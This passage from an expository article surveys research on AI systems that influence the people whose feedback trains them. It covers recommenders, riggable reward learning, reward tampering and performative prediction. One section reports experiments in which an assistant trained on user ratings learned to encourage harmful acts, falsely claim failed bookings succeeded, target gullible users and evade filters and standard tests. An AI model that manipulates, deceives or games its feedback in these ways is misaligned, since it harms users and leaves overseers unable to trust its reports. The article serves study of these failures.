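Some populations failed even when selection took place after every step, so the outer loop was not adding up rewards over a longer period. The table suggests why. A learner that regularly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it receives 0, while one that regularly defects receives −1/2. Ranking them on one step's reward therefore favours the cooperator, although either would have earned more at that step by defecting.

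The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. In three of five runs shown in the paper, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even with a discount factor of 0, which should have made it ignore the future. The agent cannot observe its previous action, so it credits its current action with rewards that partly came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each time it showed a user an article, that type of user became more interested in the topic. They also visited the site more or less often, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender learned to predict clicks. In half of the runs, an outer loop also selected among 20 copies of the recommender every ten steps, based on how accurate their predictions were.

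The outer loop improved accuracy, but it also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. This simulation, like Evans and Kasirzadeh's, is built on the assumption that content changes users. A better-trained recommender might cause more change because it is better at choosing articles, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more change than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less.

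These results may matter outside population-based training. A company that runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best figures has also built an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but if each version serves its own group of users, a version that has made its users easier to predict could have the best figures even in a very short comparison.

### Context swapping

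Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy receives the benefit, so the cooperator gains no advantage in the ranking and may even help a competitor. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of the basic learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that developers need other methods. The technique also assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another. Groups of users on a social network would rarely meet this condition, because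 they talk to each other.

### Why approval after the fact rewards flattery

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their opinions or praising their work. It can arise from the timing of the feedback that developers use in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to an objective they call final reward, which evaluates the whole interaction by the preference state at the end:

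Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

An answer can score well under this objective because it is good, or because it affects the reader in a way that makes it seem good. Flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out a problem can all have the second effect. If two answers are equally useful but readers tend to prefer one because it praises them, the reward model learns to give higher scores to praise, and further training makes the language model produce more of it.

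Final reward protects against influence even less than real-time reward does. In Bob's case, influence is the best policy even over a single step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, his preferences change and he rates being shown it at +100. If the system does nothing, he rates that at +10. His original objection never counts, because the scoring uses only the preferences he has at the end.

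A question often reveals something about the person asking it, and training can reward an assistant for tailoring its answer to that information. The assistant can exploit the information without a long-term plan because, as with clickbait, the incentive arises within a single step.

### Training a language model on users' ratings

Companies have reason to train assistants on their users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and reflect customer satisfaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all of their test conversations.

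Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down. They then updated the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from separate good and bad examples instead of direct comparisons. They used four settings:

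| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
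| Political questions | A user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy and political conversations had one exchange each, and the others had two. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme with further rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The assistant called the plan clever and told her how to stop anyone noticing. Similar training also made Gemma 2 models harmful, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

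The simulated users were much easier to please with bad advice than most real people would be. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users were susceptible and gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The assistant could see a short description of each user, and the susceptible users came across as gullible or overdependent on the assistant.

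Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others appropriately. It could exploit the minority without losing good ratings from the majority. This behaviour is also hard to notice, because only about 20 conversations in a random sample of 1,000 would involve a susceptible user.

In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible, and the assistant had to identify them without the descriptions. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the descriptions of gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. When both groups began with identical messages, the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation and made many mistakes.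 It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

This kind of targeting is harder when paid annotators provide the ratings, because the model usually has no information about the particular annotator. It can then learn only what works on annotators on average, such as general flattery.

### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

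In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, even though it had access to the tool's error message and Williams and colleagues had specified that hiding errors was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

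Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The training often left scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test unchanged. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the assistant's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not make the assistant much safer in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these tests could therefore wrongly conclude that a remedy had worked.

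Williams and colleagues also asked a trained assistant to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

### What the experiment measures

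The assistant in these experiments mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. For example, the assistant earns a good rating by lying to the user about a booking. The user's false belief counts as an induced preference shift under the broad definition of θ, but it could disappear as soon as the user discovers the truth.

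The action-advice setting comes closest to the incentive in Bob's case. The assistant's first reply influences whether the user tries something harmful, and a user who tries it gives higher ratings later. But Williams and colleagues built this reward into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They did not test any of the settings on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

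Williams and colleagues also trained assistants over horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as training methods improve. Their experiments therefore support the concern about short horizons more directly than they support the theorem about long ones.

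## When a system can steer what it learns about its goal

The recommenders and assistants described so far had a fixed measure of success, such as clicks or ratings, and could score higher by changing the people who supplied them. A value learner can also start out unsure of its goal and learn about it while acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong with this design. Developers usually learn a reward function, then train a system to maximise it. If a system does both at once, its actions can affect the feedback it learns from, so it may earn more reward by steering itself towards an easier goal.

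### A child asks a parent

In their main example, a child does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child adopts it as a goal. The banker goal then pays 10 and the doctor goal pays 1, because bankers are assumed to earn reward more easily. The child's only choice is whom to ask, and what this choice can achieve depends on what the parents would say:

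| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | Chance of the banker goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

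If the parents agree, the child discovers something that was already settled, whichever parent the child asks. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. A child who wants the most reward asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent and has no reason to prefer one. The choice of parent still decides the career when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, so the child influences the goal but cannot push it in a chosen direction.

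### The two properties defined

Let μ be an environment, which in this example is a pair of answers the parents would give. Let ξ be the learner's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. A complete history h records everything the learner does and observes. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after each complete history h.

The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment such that, for every R and h,

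P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

Facts about the environment then determine the goal, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. η assigns the banker goal if both parents would say "banker" and the doctor goal if both would say "doctor".

No such rule exists when the answers are independent. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker goal without knowing what the father would have said, so the rule must assign the banker goal to this environment. If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires the rule to assign the doctor goal to the same environment, which contradicts the first assignment.

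Unriggability is a weaker condition and concerns averages. Let

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

be the average reward function after history h, weighted by probability. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the learner follows. Otherwise it is riggable. With independent parents, the expected reward function is (R_banker + R_doctor)/2 whichever parent the child asks. With parents who are sure to disagree, it is R_banker after asking the mother and R_doctor after asking the father.

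Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence to change their beliefs in a particular direction. A forecast may make someone more or less confident that it will rain, but their average confidence across all possible forecasts equals their current confidence. Likewise, a learner's expected future belief about the environment equals its present belief under every policy. If the environment alone determines the goal, the expected goal can't depend on the policy either.

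The converse holds in a more limited sense. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history, so the two processes have the same best policies. The construction may need a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

The replacement process can assign strange goals. For the independent parents, it assigns 1.5 R_banker − 0.5 R_doctor if both would say "banker", the reverse if both would say "doctor", and 0.5 R_banker + 0.5 R_doctor if they disagree. After the mother says "banker", the child gives equal weight to the first and third goals, which average to R_banker, as before. The two processes therefore lead to the same behaviour, but that doesn't make the mother's answer evidence of which career was right all along.

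### Choosing to lose at chess

Even an unriggable learner can have a reason to manipulate its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a program will play in a chess game. If it plays white, it gets a reward when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets a reward when black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

The reward function for a white win has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the program makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the program earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. It therefore makes the swap and ends up with the opposite of the goal its designers intended.

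Something similar could happen with people's preferences. Suppose someone is equally likely to want Italian or Thai food, and only one of the two restaurants, equally likely to be either, will have a free table. Before anyone knows which, her assistant can set up an automatic message that makes her want whichever restaurant has the table. She will still want each kind of food half the time, but the assistant can now satisfy her every time, up from half. Measuring how often she wants each kind of food would not detect this influence.

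### Accepting a loss by every goal

A riggable learner may even act against all the goals it is considering. In the earlier example, the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father is sure to say "doctor". If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both goals, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

Yet asking the father is better under either goal. The banker goal gives 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and the doctor goal gives 1 and 0. The child still asks the mother, the worse choice under both goals, in order to end up with the banker goal, which gives higher numbers. Real-time reward had the same flaw in the earlier example of a person who opposes a change both before and after it happens.

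Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy would do better by every goal the learner might adopt, whatever happens. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. The best policy for a riggable process doesn't always do it either. If there were no penalty for asking the mother, for example, the child would lose nothing. But for every riggable process, we can replace the reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Adding the penalty of 1 is one such replacement.

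### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and introduce it with the example of an envelope. If designers tell a system to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the system can't affect its goal. If they instead tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. To fix this, they can specify the reward function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the system on. The system can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message isn't evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

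In general, the designers choose a default policy π₀. In each environment, the goal is whatever the original process would have learned if the system had followed π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The system may then follow a different policy, but its goal still depends on what would have happened under π₀.

They tested the repair in a small gridworld, using Q-learning. The learner starts one square from the father and two squares from the mother, in opposite directions. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and every move costs 0.1. A learner that asks neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual learner's goal is whatever she would say. The table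 shows the average reward from each learner's best policy:

| The parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Its reward by the goal it learned | Its reward by the mother's goal | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
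| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard learner can predict the mother's answer but does not get the banker goal until she answers. It therefore makes four extra moves to ask a pointless question, which leaves it worse off by both goals. In the second case, it avoids a question whose answer it can predict, because asking would leave it with the doctor goal, which is worth little, while not asking lets it count half the value of the money.

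When the parents' answers are independent, the standard learner asks the father because he is closer. This looks slightly better when judged by the goal it learns, but when the parents disagree, the learner goes to the wrong square as judged by the mother's goal.

The comparison favours the counterfactual learner by design. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the experimenters chose a default policy that visits her. With a default that visits the father, the standard learner would have asked the right parent in the third case. The counterfactual method prevents a system from choosing whose answer counts as correct, but the designers still have to make that choice.

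Making a learning process uninfluenceable also makes it harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Fixes for reward tampering

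The same idea appears among the remedies for reward tampering, in which a system alters the process that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several remedies in another gridworld. The designers want a robot to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out of it, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The robot can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner arranges to be rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

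The alternatives behave differently:

- A robot can judge its plans by its current reward function while taking into account that a new function would change its later actions. It then protects the function it has, so it avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A robot can judge its plans by its current reward function and plan as if that function would also guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid correction or to use the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds.
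- A direct learner treats what the user tells it as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible.
- A counterfactual learner uses the reward function that it would have received under a safe default policy. It predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, and collects them.

Direct and counterfactual learners can still have an incentive to gather more information, and Everitt and colleagues note that a system might do this by forcefully interrogating the user. A direct learner also depends on its designers' assumptions about how people's feedback relates to what they want. It can't check these assumptions from experience, because it never observes the intended reward.

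These remedies all keep the intended goal separate from the system's record of it, and try to remove the benefit of corrupting the record. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the intended task is fixed. This is reasonable when the task is collecting diamonds, since nothing the robot does to its reward function changes what the designers wanted.

### When the person really changes

Everitt and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms may already be tampering with their rewards if they influence users' emotions to get more likes. Evans and Kasirzadeh instead classify this user tampering as "transition tampering". They argue that the recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, while its reward function still counts clicks in the same way.

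In their comparison, θ plays a similar role to the intended goal in reward tampering, except that the recommender's actions can change θ. They conclude that three of the remedies do not transfer: direct learning, counterfactual learning and the version of current-reward planning that anticipates later changes. Their formal reason is that these remedies require θ to have no direct effect on the next state.

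In the analysis by Everitt and colleagues, a system that violates this condition may have an incentive to influence feedback because people's reactions reveal something about the environment. That incentive weakens the guarantee, but it does not by itself give a direct learner a reason to change the intended goal. The more serious problem is that recommendations affect θ, so there may be no fixed goal for the system to learn.

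Suppose a music service can lead a listener to love either jazz or folk, depending on which it plays her. Satisfying a jazz lover is worth 10 and satisfying a folk lover is worth 1. If the service's goal is to satisfy whatever taste she ends up with, then whichever genre it plays is certain to become the one it must satisfy. The numbers are the same as in the example of the child whose parents are sure to disagree, so this process is also riggable.

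The service doesn't have to deceive her or corrupt any record, because she would sincerely love the music. Before it plays anything, the only settled fact is that she could come to love either kind. An uninfluenceable process needs a rule that assigns a goal to this situation, and that fact doesn't determine which goal to assign. The designers could specify the taste she would have developed without the service, but serving those baseline preferences is a normative choice.

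The counterfactual repair also works differently here because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This is useful if the system manipulated the user into making the correction. But if the listener has come to love jazz and is glad of it, the system would disregard what she now wants. Carroll and colleagues see a related risk. They group Everitt and colleagues' work with methods that judge everything by a person's initial preferences, which can hold people to wishes they have outgrown.

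Evans and Kasirzadeh think one remedy that might transfer to recommenders is to plan with the current reward function as if it would never change. Such a recommender would first build an explicit model of what the user likes. It would then receive reward for the engagement this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks, so changing the user would no longer increase its reward.

This requires a detailed model of the user's preferences that tracks natural shifts without learning from behaviour the recommender has influenced. If someone becomes interested in politics on her own, a recommender with an outdated model would keep showing her very little political content. Updating the model from her clicks would solve this, but the model would then also learn the effects of the recommender's influence. Evans and Kasirzadeh regard the problem as unsolved.

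### Fixed preferences in assistance games

Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences has a mathematical form called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows θ, the parameter that determines the reward. The robot learns about θ from what the human does, and the human has a reason to teach it. Everitt and colleagues count this as direct learning.

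The definition describes θ as "static". It is drawn once, together with the initial state of the world, and the players' actions can change only that state. The robot can therefore change its own beliefs about the human's preferences but not the preferences themselves.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot makes office supplies for someone who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. It can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ = 1/2, making 50 of each is worth 50 and making 90 of one kind is worth only 45, so the robot does best to learn θ and make both. But if the robot could first persuade her to care only about paperclips, so that θ = 1, 90 paperclips would be worth 90 by her new preferences. A robot that scored outcomes by those preferences would have a reason to persuade her, even though it shares her reward.

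Later work has made assistance games much larger but kept the assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the human's reward, and still draws one at the start, along with the initial state.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, does allow preferences to change. A human and an assistant play many rounds, and θ can differ in each. The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

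But this guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. The model can therefore represent natural preference shifts, such as a taste that changes with age, but not ones the assistant induces. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses each θ in response to earlier rounds, and prove fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in that case. Someone whose preferences respond to help in a regular way might be easier to assist than this worst case suggests, because real people are not trying to defeat their assistants.

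## Retraining on people the model has already changed

Assistance games describe a system that learns while it acts, but most deployed systems learn in rounds. Developers train a model, release it, record how people respond and retrain it on those records. If the first version changed how people behave, the second version learns from the changed behaviour.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave this loop a mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper's other examples include recommendations, which shape preferences and therefore what people consume. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026)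 describes a navigation service that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let φ be a model's parameters, and let D(φ) be the distribution of the data that developers collect after they release that model. Perdomo and colleagues call D the distribution map. A loss ℓ(z; φ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss over one fixed distribution. Here the distribution changes with the model, so Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk

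PR(φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

They then distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A model φ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model φ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(φ_PS), the data that φ_PS itself produces.

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, developers can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces. To check that it is optimal, they would also have to know how people would respond to every other model.

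### The coin example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same numbers could describe a news site with two kinds of reader, X = +1 and X = −1. The site predicts that a reader will click on a political article with probability 1/2 + φX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εφX.

Here μ is the readers' own tendency, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects them. Let both be 0.2. If the site has no influence, readers of the first kind click with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

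The site starts with φ = 0 and predicts 1/2 for everyone. Its data show click rates of 0.7 and 0.3, so ordinary learning gives φ = 0.20. Releasing that model raises the first rate to 0.74, and retraining then gives φ = 0.24. Each round replaces φ with μ + εφ. The table follows the first kind of reader, and the second kind is its mirror image:

| Model | φ | Predicted click probability | True probability once the model is in use | Expected loss |
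|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 |
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Second retraining | 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Third retraining | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.1877 |
| Stable point, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is less accurate than the stable one, since it predicts a click probability of 0.833 when the true probability is 0.767. It still has a lower expected loss because it changes the readers more, which makes their clicks easier to predict. If p is the true click probability, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the clicks are, plus the squared error in the predicted probability. At the stable point these terms are 0.1875 and 0. At the optimum they are 0.1789 and 0.0044.

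Russell's claim that algorithms gain by making users predictable therefore holds at the optimum, but retraining would not take the site there. If the site released the optimal model and then kept retraining it, φ would fall from 0.333 to 0.267, then to 0.253, and continue back towards 0.25. The site would have to account for its own influence to stay at the optimum, and doing so would reduce its loss by only about 2%.

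The result also depends on the sign of ε. If readers react against predictions, so that ε = −0.2, the stable value is 0.167 and the optimum is 0.143. The first kind of reader then clicks with probability 0.667 at the stable value and 0.671 at the optimum. Both are closer to an even chance than the original 0.7, so even the optimal model makes readers less predictable.

### When retraining converges

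Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in φ by at least γ everywhere. It must also be smooth, meaning its slope in φ changes at most β times as fast as the data or the parameters. Finally, people must not respond too strongly to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most εd, where ε is less than γ/β. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other.

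Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2, and the distance shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.002.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A music service's predictions could alternate like this for someone who loses interest in a kind of music as soon as the service predicts she likes it.

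### The stable point can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found that this bound is sometimes too loose to be useful. In their example, every data point z equals εφ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; φ) = −βφz + (γ/2)φ².

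The performative risk is then (γ/2 − εβ)φ². The only stable point is φ = 0, unless ε = γ/β. If ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to 0, even though 0 has the highest performative risk of any model.

In an example with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and φ between −1 and 1, φ could be read as how strongly a site promotes a genre and z as how much its users have come to like it. At φ = 1, z is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. The best model on these data is φ = 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.281 if z stayed the same. But once the site releases that model, z falls to 0.5625 and the loss is −0.141. The next round gives φ = 0.5625 and a loss of −0.079 after release. Each retraining lowers the loss on the latest data, but the loss after release is higher than it was before retraining.

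Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should anticipate how people will respond. They propose first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. They also show that, under further conditions, the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. Convexity makes the optimum much easier to find.

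This is good advice for making accurate predictions, but when the data are people's preferences, following it amounts to learning how users respond to influence and then choosing the influence that makes them easiest to predict. "Worst" in this example refers only to the model's loss. The formula doesn't include users' welfare, and the users who lose interest in the genre may be no worse off.

### What a good fit shows about preferences

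Once the news site's model has settled, it predicts a click rate of 0.75 and readers click 75% of the time. Without the system, the rate would have been 70%, but the site's records do not show this, just as the log of Alice's orders does not show what she would have ordered without the system. The records also do not show whether readers are glad of the extra political articles. A stable model fits the behavior of the people it has changed, whether or not they regret their clicks.

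Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how general the problem is. A prediction is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. Perdomo proves that developers can always find predictors that are calibrated on the outcomes the predictions help to cause, even if people respond to them erratically. Unlike retraining, the method needs no smoothness condition. When outcomes are 0 or 1, these predictors are also performatively stable, but they can still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk.

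In an extreme case, a listener is so suggestible that her chance of liking a song always equals the chance the music service predicts. If the service predicts 50% for every song, she likes half of them, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated. If it predicts 100% for jazz and 0% for folk, she likes all the jazz and none of the folk, so its predictions are still calibrated and it now makes no errors. It would do just as well with the two genres swapped. Training for accuracy therefore rewards giving her a definite taste, whichever one it is and whatever she liked before.

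### A model of changing tastes

In the basic theory of performative prediction, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, people respond to each model as if it were the first one released. Under this assumption, if the news site went back to φ = 0, its readers' click rate would return to 0.7 immediately. The assumption suits drivers choosing a road better than listeners who have acquired a taste. Some later versions of the theory let the response depend on earlier models.

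Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model the gradual change directly. They represent a person's preferences θₜ and each item q as arrows of length 1 in a space whose dimensions could be genres or themes. The person's affinity for an item is the inner product θₜ·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each recommendation, the preferences become

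θₜ + η(θₜ·q)q,

rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how impressionable the person is. Someone who already likes an item moves towards it, and someone who dislikes it moves away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

If a service recommends the same item every time, the person's preferences converge to q if the initial affinity is positive and to −q if it is negative. Dean and Morgenstern derive the exact path. With a constant η, the affinity aₜ = θₜ·q satisfies

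1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

Suppose a listener has an affinity of 0.1 for a jazz album, and η = 0.1. After 10 recommendations her affinity is about 0.25, after 25 it is 0.74, and after 50 it is above 0.99. If her affinity had started at −0.1, the same 50 recommendations would have brought it below −0.99.

Maximising affinity is therefore almost trivial in this model, because the service only has to find something the person slightly likes and keep recommending it. Its total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long it continues. So high ratings are not evidence that the service understood what the person liked at the start.

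Dean and Morgenstern also score recommendations by θₜ·θ₀, the agreement between the person's present and initial preferences. After 50 recommendations of the jazz album, this listener's affinity for it is almost perfect, but θₜ·θ₀ is only about 0.18. A service that retrained on her recent ratings would measure her new taste accurately but could not recover her old taste from those ratings.

Such changes can also occur without personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work with the same rule in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. The population still almost surely ends up at two opposite poles. A comparison with a random feed would miss this effect, as it would in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation.

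The rule is an assumption about people, and it leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which would lower affinity as the album repeats. If the listener got bored enough, the service would have to vary its choices, and the listener's preferences might never converge on jazz.

### How far a platform can move its users

Whether a platform gains from steering people depends on how much it can change them. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this. For each user u, let z(u) be some recorded quantity under the platform's present behaviour, and let z_f(u) be what it would be if the platform took action f. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

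P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

For instance, z could be the minutes a viewer spends each day on radical videos. Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and a new ranking would change these to 40, 20 and 15. Counting increases and decreases alike, the changes are 30, 0 and 15 minutes. The average is 15, so the platform's performative power is at least 15 minutes. An investigator can establish such a minimum by measuring the effect of a single action, without knowing what the platform is trying to achieve. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's overview *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the measure applies both to what a platform could do and to what it has already done.

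Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people. A firm with little of this power can do almost no better than train on the data it has, while one with a lot may gain by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In their market model, a monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions. Competition reduces this power, which can fall to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes.

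That model concerns people who spend effort or money to change their features and get a better prediction, such as creators who alter their videos to rank higher. Viewers who slowly acquire a taste may not notice the change, so they would have no reason to switch to a competitor. It is unclear how far the result about competition applies to them.

The measure also depends on the choice of z. Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating the measure for viewers from the effect of an item's position on the screen. People click more on whatever is at the top, but this may be unrelated to their tastes. Performative power over clicks can therefore be high even if the system hasn't changed anyone's preferences.

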